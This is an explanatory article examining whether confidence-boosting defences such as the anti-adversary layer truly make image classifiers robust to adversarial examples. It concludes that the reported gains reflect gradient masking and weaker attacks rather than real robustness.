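# Does boosting a classifier's confidence in its predicted label make it robust to adversarial examples?

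## Classifiers, confidence and adversarial attacks

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "ship". Most modern ones are neural networks, which learn the task from large collections of labelled pictures. Researchers have known since about 2013 that someone can make these networks return the wrong label by changing a picture very slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice. A picture altered in this way is called an adversarial example.

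Among the hundreds of proposed defences against adversarial examples, one family leaves the trained network unchanged and adds a step that makes it more confident in whatever label it already predicts. The clearest case is the anti-adversary layer, which Motasem Alfarra and colleagues published in 2022. The trained network is the base classifier, and the network with the added step is the boosted classifier. People disagree about whether such a step removes adversarial examples or only makes them harder for certain attacks to find.

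### From pixels to a label

A colour picture reaches the network as a long list of numbers, three per pixel, for the brightness of red, green and blue. The network's last layer turns them into one raw score for each label. These scores are the logits, and they can be any size, positive or negative. A formula called softmax then converts the logits $z$ into probabilities $p$ that lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1:

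$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The predicted label is the one with the largest logit. It also has the largest probability, because softmax keeps the order of the scores. Confidence means the probability of the predicted label. ("Probability" is a generous word here, since nothing in the formula makes a network with a confidence of 0.9 right nine times in ten.)

Two more quantities depend on the correct label, which the person running a test knows. The margin is the correct label's logit minus the largest other logit. The cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, so it is close to zero when the network is confident and right, and large when it is confident and wrong. Suppose a classifier with three labels looks at a picture and produces the logits 2, 1 and −1:

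| | cat | dog | ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Probability | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.035 |
| Margin, if this label is correct | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Cross-entropy loss, if this label is correct | 0.349 | 1.349 | 3.349 |

The prediction is "cat", with a confidence of 0.705. If the picture shows a cat, the margin is 1 and the loss is 0.349. If it shows a dog, the same output is wrong, with a margin of −1 and a loss of 1.349. A negative margin always means a mistake, but no threshold on the cross-entropy loss separates right answers from wrong ones. With three labels, for example, a loss of 0.8 can occur with either.

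Confidence can also change while the label stays the same. Multiplying all three logits by ten leaves the prediction as "cat" but raises the confidence to about 0.99995. Croce and Hein (2020) note in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that multiplying a classifier's logits by any positive constant doesn't change its decision on any input.

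### The budget and robust accuracy

On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, an attacker is usually allowed to change each pixel value by at most 8/255. Image files store brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255, so the attacker can move every value at once by up to eight steps in either direction, about 3% of the full range. An adversarial example is then a picture that the classifier gets wrong and that is within this limit of a correctly classified original.

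Real attackers don't have to stay within such a limit. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that limits of this kind match real threats poorly, but defend them as precise enough to test. They argue that a classifier that fails within the limit will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a classifier labels correctly under every allowed perturbation. Researchers can't check every perturbation, because a CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and with up to 17 settings for each, the number of allowed variants has about 3,780 digits. Instead, they use search procedures, called attacks, to look for adversarial examples, which are allowed variants that the classifier mislabels. An attack that finds one proves that the classifier isn't robust on that picture, but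 an attack that finds none may have searched poorly, so its failure doesn't prove that none exists.

Take 100 test pictures, of which the classifier labels 88 correctly before any attack. If an attack breaks 25 of these, the measured robust accuracy is 63%. The true figure cannot be higher, but it can be much lower, since a better attack might break 40 more. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, put it as a choice between two kinds of evidence. A mathematical proof can give a lower bound on robustness, at much greater effort, while an attack can only ever give an upper bound. (Many papers use "robust accuracy" for the measured number as well, which makes it easy to forget the difference.)

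The gap between the bound and the truth can be very large. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) retested a defence that cleaned up ImageNet photographs before classifying them. It kept 75% accuracy under the original evaluation but 0% under their attack. They call the gap "obscurity", defined as the true risk from adversarial inputs minus the risk measured with one particular attack. A defence can get the same good score by having few adversarial examples or by having high obscurity.

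Even a network with real robustness can appear more robust than it is. In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019), two attacks on a network trained to resist adversarial changes to handwritten digits gave upper bounds on its robustness that differed by more than 22 percentage points.

### What attacks read

Attacks differ in how they search and in what information they use. The information matters more for confidence-boosting defences, because changing the probabilities without changing the label will disrupt some attacks but not others.

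Gradient-based attacks need full access to the network. The gradient tells the attacker, for every pixel value, whether raising it a little would raise or lower the loss, and by how much. The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued was about as strong as any attack relying on gradients could be. It starts from the original picture or a random point within the budget. It computes the gradient of the loss, usually cross-entropy, and moves every pixel value by a small fixed step, say 2/255, in whichever direction raises the loss. Any value that has strayed more than 8/255 from the original goes back to the limit. Then it repeats, often a hundred times or more. In symbols,

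$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\big)$$

where $x^t$ is the picture after $t$ steps, $y$ the correct label, $L$ the loss, $\alpha$ the step size and $\Pi$ the operation that pulls the picture back inside the budget.

A poorly chosen step size can make a network look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD (APGD) to adjust the step size automatically. It starts with a step of twice the budget. At set checkpoints, it halves the step and resumes from the best image so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss or if the best result has stalled. The user chooses only the number of steps. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of six versions of PGD on 32 of 43 models.

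Score-based attacks send images to the model and use the logits or probabilities it returns, without access to the model's gradients. The best known is Square, which tries random changes to the image and keeps those that move the scores toward a wrong label. Another, SPSA, estimates a gradient by changing the image slightly in random directions and comparing the scores.

Decision-based attacks use only the predicted label. An early one starts from a picture that the network already misclassifies and gradually moves it toward the original while keeping the label wrong. RayS is a more recent attack of this type, built for the per-pixel budget. Each query reveals less when it returns only a label, so these attacks tend to need many queries.

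In a transfer attack, the attacker finds perturbations on one model and applies them to another. This works because networks trained for the same task often make the same mistakes. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) describes a test on digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. The attackers trained a simple substitute model on the labels from 800 queries. Perturbations built on the substitute fooled Amazon's classifier 96% of the time and Google's 89%, though with a far larger budget than 8/255. The obvious substitute for a boosted classifier is its own base classifier.

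Any of these attacks can also be adaptive, meaning that the attacker designed it knowing how the particular defence works. Carlini and colleagues think tests without adaptive attacks have very little value, on the principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows how it works.

### AutoAttack

Running every attack with good settings takes skill, and people who propose a defence have little incentive to break it. AutoAttack, also by Croce and Hein, is a fixed package of four attacks that needs no tuning:

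- APGD on the cross-entropy loss.
- APGD on a loss called the difference of logits ratio, aimed at nine wrong labels in turn. In its basic form this loss is minus the margin divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. In the three-label example, with "cat" correct, it is −1/3, and it stays −1/3 when all the logits grow tenfold.
- FAB, a gradient-based attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, also with nine target labels.
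- Square, with 5,000 queries per picture.

AutoAttack counts a picture as broken if any one of its four attacks succeeds. Using several attacks matters because a single one can fail almost completely. One CIFAR-10 network kept 89.48% accuracy under APGD with the cross-entropy loss but 0% with the logit-ratio loss. Across 49 models with no random component, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the model's original paper reported in all but one case, and more than 10 points lower in 13 cases.

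Accuracy under AutoAttack is still an upper bound on robust accuracy. Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimum test and built it with ordinary fixed networks in mind. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) warn that it does not suit defences that run their own optimisation each time they classify a picture, such as the anti-adversary layer.

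Adversarial training is the defence that has held up best under such tests. Engineers run an attack such as PGD against the network throughout its training and train it to label the altered images correctly. Most of the base classifiers in experiments on confidence boosting were trained this way.

Adversarially trained models resist many attacks but still fail often. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected 98 such CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack. Their average robust accuracy was 53.44% at the 8/255 budget. The best model reached 75.28%, and its accuracy on unaltered pictures was 93.6%, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier. Given these results, an add-on that needs little extra compute would be a substantial advance if it raised robust accuracy by even five points.

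### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when attacks can't get useful gradients from a model, but its adversarial examples still exist. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* introduced the term in 2016, and one of the defences it examined relied on raising the model's confidence.

That defence, defensive distillation, trained a network with its logits divided by a constant, typically 100, and removed the division when the network went into use. The network had learned to compensate for the division, so its logits were now roughly a hundred times larger than usual and its confidence was close to 1 on nearly every input. The success rates of existing attacks fell from 95% to 0.5%. But Carlini and Wagner found that several of these attacks failed because the gradients had become too small for 32-bit numbers to hold.

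In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) modified an attack that defensive distillation had stopped. They divided the logits by 100 again before computing gradients and made two other minor changes. The attack then succeeded on 96.4% of digit images. The same attack succeeded 86% of the time against an ordinary network, so there was no sign that distillation had made the network safer. Transfer attacks also succeeded, because the attacker's substitute network had never been distilled and its gradients were intact.

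Other defences besides distillation have relied on masked gradients. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single leading conference and found that seven did so. They broke six of the seven completely and the other one partly. Researchers can easily mistake masked gradients for robustness, because measured accuracy rises whether a defence removes adversarial examples or only keeps the attack from finding them. Researchers who see the accuracy they hoped for also have little reason to keep attacking.

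Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs. The most useful one here is an attack without gradients beating attacks that use them. This should not happen, because the gradient gives an attack extra information. In the AutoAttack tests, the best gradient-based attack left one network with 32.34% accuracy, while Square, which uses no gradients, left it with 20.44%. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) reports that the gradient-free attack SPSA was weaker than the gradient-based PGD on every type of classifier except one, and treats that exception as evidence of masking.

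The five signs can reveal gradient masking, but their absence does not rule it out. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), Popovic, Paudel and colleagues objected that researchers had begun to treat a clean result on all five as proof that a defence was sound, although some defences that mask gradients do not fit the list. The check that compares attacks with and without gradients is also limited when a defence works by changing confidence, because Square and SPSA use the model's scores, which boosting changes too.

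## The anti-adversary layer and its reported gains

Attacks such as PGD lower a classifier's confidence in the correct label step by step until another label overtakes it. In *Combating Adversaries with Anti-adversaries*, Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022) proposed running this procedure in reverse before each classification. Their layer, placed in front of a trained network, changes each image to raise the network's confidence in its predicted label, moving the image away from the boundary where the label would change. They expected this extra distance to hinder attackers.

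### The algorithm

The layer has no access to the correct label, so it works with the base classifier's prediction instead. For each picture, it does the following:

1. Run the base classifier and note the predicted label.
2. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss for that label, and move every pixel value by a fixed amount α in whichever direction lowers the loss.
3. Repeat the second step from the new position, until the picture has moved K times.
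4. Run the base classifier on the moved picture and return its output.

In symbols, the shift $\gamma$ starts at zero and changes by

$$\gamma^{k+1} = \gamma^k - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\gamma^k} L(f(x+\gamma^k), \hat{y})\big)$$

and the boosted classifier is $g(x) = f(x+\gamma^K)$, where $f$ is the base classifier and $\hat{y}$ its predicted label for the original picture $x$. This is almost the PGD update. The differences are a minus sign in place of a plus, the predicted label in place of the correct one, and no operation that pulls the picture back inside a budget.

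The usual settings are K = 2 and α = 0.15, with pixel values running from 0 to 1, so each step is about 38/255. That is nearly five times the 8/255 that the attacker is allowed in total. After two steps, a pixel value is normally either unchanged or 0.30 from where it started, which is more than nine times the attacker's limit. The defender can make such large changes because nobody has to look at the altered picture.

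In the earlier example, a network labels a picture "cat" with a confidence of 0.705. The layer shifts the pixels in a direction that raises this confidence, perhaps to 0.999. It does the same if the picture shows a dog, which makes the network more confident in the wrong label.

The layer also changes the gradients that an attacker sees. The sign operation returns only −1, 0 or 1, so a tiny change to the input picture usually leaves the shift unchanged. An attacker who differentiates the whole boosted classifier therefore gets the base classifier's gradient at the shifted picture, which can be far from the picture the attacker is trying to alter.

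Alfarra and colleagues backed the idea with a theorem about the number of queries that one simple score-based attack needs. In the appendix to an earlier version under the same title, Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021) extended it to attacks that follow the gradient. Suppose the attacker climbs the loss with a step size $a$, scaled so that 1 is the largest value the theorem allows, and the layer answers with a single downhill step of size $(1-c)a$. The two steps partly cancel and leave the attacker with a step of size $ca$. If $c$ is zero or negative, the attacker makes no progress at all. If $c$ lies between 0 and 1, the number of steps that guarantees success grows by the factor

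$$G(c) = \frac{2-a}{(2-ac)\,c}$$

With $a = 1$ and $c = 0.1$, for instance, the attacker needs about 5.3 times as many steps.

The theorem is weaker support than it looks. Its proof subtracts the layer's shift from the attacker's picture, as if each query moved that picture back. In practice, the layer computes the shift inside the classifier and then discards it, leaving the attacker's picture unchanged. The theorem also defines a successful attack as one that reaches a point where the gradient is small, which doesn't necessarily change the label.

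### Retraining and clean accuracy

The anti-adversary layer's main attraction is that it needs no training. It works with any trained network whose gradients the defender can compute. By contrast, TRADES, a well-known form of adversarial training, takes 150 to 200 times as long as ordinary training, according to *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (Kulkarni and Weng, 2024).

Adversarial training also tends to reduce clean accuracy, which is accuracy on unaltered pictures. The layer should avoid this because it only raises confidence in the label the base classifier has already chosen. On CIFAR-10, Alfarra and colleagues found no change in clean accuracy for three of their five base classifiers. The other two dropped by 0.04 and 0.03 percentage points, a net loss of four and three pictures in a test set of 10,000. The largest drop at the usual settings was on CIFAR-100,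 a similar collection with 100 classes, where one base classifier fell from 59.37% to 58.42%.

They compared the layer with SND, a defence that adds a little random noise to each input. Adding SND to an adversarially trained network lowered the network's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88.25% to 70.03% and its accuracy under AutoAttack from 60.53% to 27.04%.

### Results under gradient-based attacks

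For the main test, Alfarra and colleagues downloaded networks that other researchers had made robust by adversarial training, and added the layer without changing any weights. The networks came from several training methods. TRADES and MART add terms to the training loss, ImageNet-Pre starts from a network trained on the much larger ImageNet, HYDRA prunes connections from the network, and AWP perturbs both the network's weights and its training pictures. The researchers ran the attacks from AutoAttack on the full test sets, with the usual budget of 8/255.

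Each cell below gives the accuracy in percent without the layer and then with it. "APGD-DLR" is APGD with the logit-ratio loss.

| Base classifier | Clean | APGD | APGD-DLR | FAB | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | | |
| TRADES | 84.92 → 84.88 | 55.31 → 77.20 | 53.12 → 77.05 | 53.55 → 83.38 | 53.11 → 71.71 |
| ImageNet-Pre | 87.11 → 87.11 | 57.65 → 78.76 | 55.32 → 79.02 | 55.69 → 85.07 | 55.31 → 76.01 |
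| MART | 87.50 → 87.50 | 62.18 → 81.07 | 56.80 → 80.54 | 57.34 → 86.52 | 56.75 → 76.76 |
| HYDRA | 88.98 → 88.95 | 60.13 → 80.37 | 57.66 → 81.42 | 58.42 → 87.92 | 57.64 → 76.39 |
| AWP | 88.25 → 88.25 | 63.81 → 80.65 | 60.53 → 81.47 | 60.98 → 87.06 | 60.53 → 79.21 |
| **CIFAR-100** | | | | | |
| ImageNet-Pre | 59.37 → 58.42 | 33.45 → 47.63 | 29.03 → 45.29 | 29.34 → 53.57 | 28.96 → 40.68 |
| AWP | 60.38 → 60.38 | 33.56 → 44.21 | 29.16 → 40.32 | 29.48 → 50.76 | 29.15 → 39.57 |

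Accuracy under AutoAttack rose by an average of about 19 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 points on CIFAR-100. With AWP, the strongest base classifier on CIFAR-10, it went from 60.53% to 79.21%. For comparison, the best model in the 2026 VanillaBench collection reached 75.28%. If 79.21% were the true robust accuracy, two quick adjustments to each picture would have beaten years of later work on training. (RobustBench would not have listed the result, since it excludes models that run an optimisation during inference, as Croce and colleagues note.)

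FAB's results changed the most. It fooled the plain AWP network on about 27 of every 100 test pictures, but the boosted one on only about one. A change that large could also mean that FAB had stopped working properly.

Boosting also widened the gap between individual gradient-based attacks and the full AutoAttack package. On the plain CIFAR-10 networks, APGD-DLR alone always came within 0.05 points of the full AutoAttack result. On the boosted networks, accuracy under AutoAttack was 1.4 to 5.3 points lower than under the best gradient-based attack, so no single gradient-based attack found all the adversarial examples that AutoAttack found.

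How much these results prove depends on what the attacker knew. In the 2022 paper, Alfarra and colleagues call the tests "white-box", meaning that the attacker has full access to the classifier. In the main text of the 2021 version, they called the same tests "grey-box" because the attacks used only the classifier's outputs and gradients. The older name is more accurate, because none of the attacks in AutoAttack uses the fact that the classifier shifts its input first.

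### Step size and number of steps

Alfarra and colleagues also varied the layer's step size and number of steps, using the AWP network on CIFAR-10. With two steps, they tried seven step sizes from 8/255 to 0.3. Clean accuracy barely changed, and at every size the layer raised accuracy by at least 10 points, both under AutoAttack and under Square alone. With the step size fixed at 0.15, accuracy under attack rose with each added step from one to three. In the appendix, they went up to five steps, and it continued to rise.

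The same appendix has results for the cheapest version, with a single step. These are the gains in accuracy under AutoAttack, in percentage points:

| Base classifier | One step of 10/255 | One step of 0.15 | Two steps of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Pre, CIFAR-10 | 3.46 | 17.32 | 20.70 |
| MART, CIFAR-10 | 7.73 | 10.67 | 20.01 |
| HYDRA, CIFAR-10 | 11.34 | 15.95 | 18.75 |
| AWP, CIFAR-10 | 8.04 | 13.34 | 18.68 |
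| ImageNet-Pre, CIFAR-100 | 1.65 | 2.38 | 11.72 |
| AWP, CIFAR-100 | 1.00 | 5.73 | 10.42 |

The gains grow with the size of the push in every row. The authors took this as support for their hypothesis that the more effectively a layer raises confidence, the more robust the classifier becomes. But the pattern fits equally well with high confidence merely disrupting the attacks, since higher confidence should then disrupt them more.

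The layer has done less well on CLIP, a very different classifier that labels a picture by finding the text that matches it best. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, adapted the layer as a baseline, using two steps and limiting the total shift to 4/255. They ran PGD on plain CLIP, so the attack did not account for the layer, and averaged the results over 16 image datasets. With an attack budget of 1/255, the layer raised accuracy under attack from 2.70% to 12.01%. With a budget of 4/255, accuracy rose from 0.09% to only 0.53%. Clean accuracy fell from 61.51% to 57.35%.

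The CLIP version must have changed some labels, because returning plain CLIP's label for every picture would have left both clean accuracy and accuracy under this attack unchanged. This is probably because Xing and colleagues directly raised the picture's match with the top text instead of lowering the cross-entropy loss. Doing so can also raise the picture's match with other texts, and one of them may overtake the top text.

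### The cost of inference

An ordinary classifier runs each picture through the network once, which is called a forward pass. With the layer, each picture needs K + 1 forward passes and K backward passes, which compute gradients. For the usual K = 2, that is three forward and two backward, because the pass that gives the predicted label can also serve the first gradient step. Alfarra and colleagues call the extra computation marginal when K is small.

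Croce and colleagues found that inference with the anti-adversary layer takes eight times as long as with the base classifier alone, which matters to anyone paying for the computing. They also noticed that the official code makes one more forward pass than it needs. Their measurement is about what one would expect if a backward pass takes roughly as long as two forward passes. The algorithm then takes as long as seven forward passes, and the extra pass brings the total to eight. By the same estimate, running five steps would take as long as about sixteen forward passes.

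Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023) report in *Robust Feature Inference* that defences that adapt to each picture take between 2 and 500 times as long as the base model at inference. The anti-adversary layer takes eight times as long, which is near the low end of that range. Whether the slowdown is worthwhile depends on whether the reported 19-point gain is real.

### The authors' concession

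Alfarra and colleagues themselves described an attack that gets around the layer. The layer depends entirely on the base classifier's first prediction. An attacker who knows this can ignore the layer, search for a perturbation that makes the base classifier give the wrong label, and submit the perturbed input. The layer then raises the network's confidence in that wrong label. The authors accepted that any perturbation that fools the base classifier in this way also fools the boosted one.

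They didn't treat this as a serious problem. They described such a fully informed attacker as the least realistic kind, and argued that the boosted classifier's worst-case accuracy is "lower bounded" by that of the base classifier. On this view, the layer helps against less informed attackers and does no harm against the best-informed ones. They did not report measured accuracy under the attack they had described.

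Kulkarni and Weng faced the same difficulty with their own defence, which uses a first prediction to decide which of the network's neurons to keep active. They called this dependence on the first prediction "an obvious limitation" and noted that the defence would not improve robustness to perturbations transferred from the base model. So they changed the defence to take its first prediction from an average over several noisy copies of the picture.

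The concession implies an upper bound on the boosted classifier's robust accuracy, whereas Alfarra and colleagues stated a lower bound. If everything that fools the base classifier also fools the boosted one, then the boosted classifier has at least as many adversarial examples, and its robust accuracy can't be higher than the base classifier's. A lower bound needs a different premise, that the layer never turns a correct label into a wrong one. Alfarra and colleagues claimed this elsewhere in the paper, and if both premises hold, the two classifiers have exactly the same robust accuracy.

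In the authors' own table, AutoAttack cuts the plain AWP network's accuracy to 60.53%. By their argument, the same perturbations also work on the boosted network, so its robust accuracy is at most 60.53%. The reported figure is 79.21%, almost 19 points higher. For at least that share of the test images, AutoAttack found a working adversarial example when it attacked the plain network but failed to find one when it attacked the boosted network directly.

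## Whether boosting confidence changes any decision

The mismatch between 60.53% and 79.21% concerns a single network, but Croce and colleagues gave a more general reason to expect no real gain. Raising a classifier's confidence in its prediction doesn't change the prediction, so the boosted classifier has the same decision boundary as the base classifier. They concluded that any measured improvement can only come from obfuscation.

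### The argument and its proof

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Robust accuracy depends only on the labels that a classifier returns.
2. The boosted classifier gives every input the same label as the base classifier, including inputs that an attacker has altered.
3. The two classifiers therefore have the same adversarial examples, and the same robust accuracy at every budget.

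The premise about robust accuracy follows from the definition of an adversarial example, which involves only the perturbation budget and the label. A wrong label counts the same at a confidence of 0.51 as at 0.999.

Confidence can matter in practice when a tool has to decide case by case whether to act on a classifier's output or pass the case to a person. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, give the example of a radiology triage tool. Boosting would probably make such a tool worse. It raises confidence in wrong labels too, so the tool would pass fewer of the classifier's mistakes to a person.

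The proof takes only a few lines. Let $F(u)$ be the base classifier's label for a picture $u$, and $G(u)$ the boosted classifier's label. Take a test picture with correct label $y$, and let $B$ be the set of all variants that the budget allows. If $F(u) = G(u)$ for every $u$, then

$$\{u \in B : G(u) \neq y\} = \{u \in B : F(u) \neq y\}$$

These are the two classifiers' sets of adversarial examples. A classifier is robust on the test picture exactly when its set is empty, so both classifiers are robust on the same pictures. The proof holds for any size or shape of $B$, any kind of network and any training method.

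If the two classifiers label a few inputs differently, a test picture can be robust for one and not the other only if they disagree on at least one allowed variant of it. Their robust accuracies therefore differ by at most the share of test pictures that have such a variant. For a real gain of 19 points, the layer would have to change the label of at least one allowed variant for at least 19% of the test pictures.

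### A linear example

Suppose a classifier labels pictures as "cat" or "dog", and each picture consists of 100 values between 0 and 1. The classifier's margin for "cat" is a weighted sum of these values plus a constant, and every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. Moving every value by $d$ in the direction that favours "cat" raises the margin by 100 × 0.1 × $d$, or 10$d$. Moving every value the other way lowers it by the same amount.

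A picture of a cat has a margin of 0.2. The anti-adversary layer takes two steps of 0.15, which raise the margin from 0.2 to 3.2 and the confidence from 0.55 to 0.96.

Now an attacker moves every value of the original picture by 8/255, or about 0.031, in the direction that favours "dog". The base margin falls by 0.31, to about −0.11, and the base classifier predicts "dog". When the boosted classifier receives the same altered picture, the layer starts from that wrong prediction and strengthens it:

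| | Base margin | Base label | Boosted margin | Boosted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 0.20 | cat | 3.20 | cat |
| Attacked picture | −0.11 | dog | −3.11 | dog |

In both classifiers, the label changes where the base margin is zero. The attacker reaches that point by changing every input value by 0.02, just over 5/255. There, the boosted margin jumps from 3 to −3, so an attacker who watches only that margin can't tell beforehand that the boundary is close.

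### An exact case: temperature scaling

The simplest way to boost confidence is to divide all the logits by a positive number below one, called the temperature. This multiplies them all by the same positive constant, so no label changes and the argument applies exactly.

In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) boosted the confidence of a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Its accuracy on unaltered reviews was 88.96% before and after boosting. Under PWWS, an attack that replaces individual words, its accuracy rose from 20.42% to 59.29%. Boosting changed none of the predicted labels, so every altered review that fooled the original network still fooled the boosted one, and the gain of almost 39 points came entirely from the attack's failure to find these reviews.

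Raina and colleagues then let the attacker correct for the overconfidence. The attacker chose a new temperature that brought the confidence back to a sensible range, searched for adversarial examples on that version of the network, and submitted them to the overconfident one. Accuracy fell to 20.45%, almost exactly what it had been under attack before the confidence was boosted.

They also tried a temperature so high that average confidence fell to 50.00007%, barely above an even split between two labels. Accuracy under DeepWordBug, an attack that changes individual characters, still rose from 20.11% to 32.18%. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that high confidence protects a classifier, but it makes sense if extremely high and extremely low confidence both disrupt the attack.

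### Overshooting

The anti-adversary layer changes the picture and runs the network again, rather than rescaling the logits, so the label stays the same only if the network gives the changed picture the same label. This can fail in two ways, although Alfarra and colleagues say it holds "by construction" because the layer minimises the loss for the predicted label.

Boosting confidence in the predicted label can change the prediction, because another label's probability can rise by more. Suppose the probabilities of three labels start at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 and end at 0.42, 0.50 and 0.08. The loss for the first label falls, but the classifier now predicts the second. This can't happen if the originally predicted label ends with a probability above one half, since no other label can then exceed it.

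The steps can also overshoot. A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes to a picture, but the layer's usual step changes each pixel value by 0.15. For example, a network for one-pixel pictures might predict "cat" for values between 0.40 and 0.50 and "dog" for all others, with the highest "cat" score at 0.45. At 0.42, the "cat" score rises with the pixel value, so the layer increases the value. A step of 0.15 takes it to 0.57, outside the "cat" range, and the label changes to "dog". A step of 10/255 takes it to about 0.46, and the label stays "cat". The linear classifier above can't overshoot, because its slope is the same everywhere.

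Croce and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the layer sometimes changes the decision boundary. They attribute this to numerical inaccuracies and say it is rare and disappears with a smaller step size. That sounds more like overshooting than rounding error, since a smaller step doesn't make a computer's arithmetic more precise.

The clean accuracies that Alfarra and colleagues reported mostly fit this explanation:

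| Base classifier | No layer | One step of 10/255 | One step of 0.15 | Two steps of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Pre, CIFAR-10 | 87.11 | 87.11 | 87.02 | 87.11 |
| MART, CIFAR-10 | 87.50 | 87.50 | 87.29 | 87.50 |
| HYDRA, CIFAR-10 | 88.98 | 88.98 | 88.93 | 88.95 |
| AWP, CIFAR-10 | 88.25 | 88.25 | 88.10 | 88.25 |
| ImageNet-Pre, CIFAR-100 | 59.37 | 59.29 | 59.24 | 58.42 |
| AWP, CIFAR-100 | 60.38 | 60.38 | 60.38 | 60.38 |

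On CIFAR-10, the small step changed nothing, while a single step of 0.15 lost between 5 and 21 correct classifications out of 10,000. A second step recovered most of them. The one-pixel example suggests why. Its second step moves the picture from 0.57 back towards the "cat" region and lands on 0.42, where the picture began. The CIFAR-100 version of ImageNet-Pre is an exception, with a net loss that grew from 13 pictures after one step to 95 after two.

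These figures probably understate how often the layer changes labels, because corrections and new mistakes cancel out. They also come from unaltered pictures, but the argument holds only if the layer leaves the labels of attacked pictures unchanged too.

Kalita and Singh prove an inequality that helps to identify the pictures most at risk. If $\Delta$ is the change in the logits when a picture moves, the label can change only if the gap between the two largest logits was at most

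$$\sqrt{2}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert_2$$

Pictures with a small gap are therefore the easiest to relabel by accident. Adversarial examples that have only just crossed the boundary tend to have a small gap, as Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) observed in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*.

### Whether accidental changes could add robustness

If the layer sometimes relabels attacked pictures, it might correct some of them. To make a vulnerable picture robust, though, it would have to correct every adversarial example within the budget without mislabeling any variant that the base classifier gets right. Mislabeling a single variant is enough to make a robust picture vulnerable.

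Suppose a picture has 1,000 adversarial examples and the layer has a 99% chance of correcting each one, independently of the others. The chance that it corrects all of them is about 0.004%. Real label changes aren't independent, so the true chance could be much higher, but the attacker still needs only one example that the layer fails to correct. An attacker with some budget left can also push a picture further past the decision boundary, where an accidental correction is less likely.

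The gains also appear where the layer seems to change no labels. With one step of 10/255, HYDRA's clean accuracy stayed at 88.98%, yet its accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 11.34 points. The layer could still have changed labels on attacked pictures, but accidental changes common enough to produce that gain would probably have affected clean accuracy too.

Actual rounding errors are no more promising as a defence. *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs* (2025) examines the effect of a graphics processor adding the same numbers in a different order. Each addition is rounded, so the order slightly changes the total, which can be enough to change the label of an unaltered input near the decision boundary. Tests that ignore this effect may overestimate robustness by up to 4.6%.

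Attackers can also search for rounding errors deliberately. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) describes a search that used them to produce adversarial examples against classifiers with supposedly proven robustness. It succeeded in up to 15% of cases against a neural network and in more than half against random linear classifiers. A defence that deliberately changes labels, and tends to correct them, might do better than one that changes them only through rounding errors, but it would do more than boost confidence.

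### The attacker moves first

Alfarra and colleagues expected the layer to help because it moves a picture away from the decision boundary. In the linear example, the attack still succeeds even though the layer moves the picture away from the boundary.

The layer computes its shift from the picture after the attacker has altered it. If the altered picture has already crossed the decision boundary, the layer moves it deeper into the wrong region without moving the boundary.

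Boosting confidence would protect the cat picture if the defender could do it before the attack. If the defender shifted the picture until its margin was 3.2, published that version, and let attackers change only that version by up to 8/255, they could lower the margin only to about 2.89, so every attack would fail. But for robust accuracy, the attacker's budget is measured from the original picture, and a defender who classifies pictures sent in by strangers can't shift them before they are attacked.

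### Confidence and distance to the boundary

The intuition also assumes that high confidence means a large distance from the boundary. Ngnawé and colleagues define this distance as the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label. It depends only on labels, so if two classifiers assign the same label to every possible picture, each picture is equally far from the boundary in both. Confidence, however, depends on the classifier's scores at one point.

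*Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (Asante, Tetteh and colleagues, 2026) proves that a classifier can have an arbitrarily large margin and an arbitrarily small loss at a picture while its logits change arbitrarily fast nearby. The proof uses a classifier with two labels. The correct label's logit is $A$ at the picture and falls by $n$ for each unit of distance in one direction, while the other logit is always zero. The margin at the picture is therefore $A$, and the boundary is $A/n$ away.

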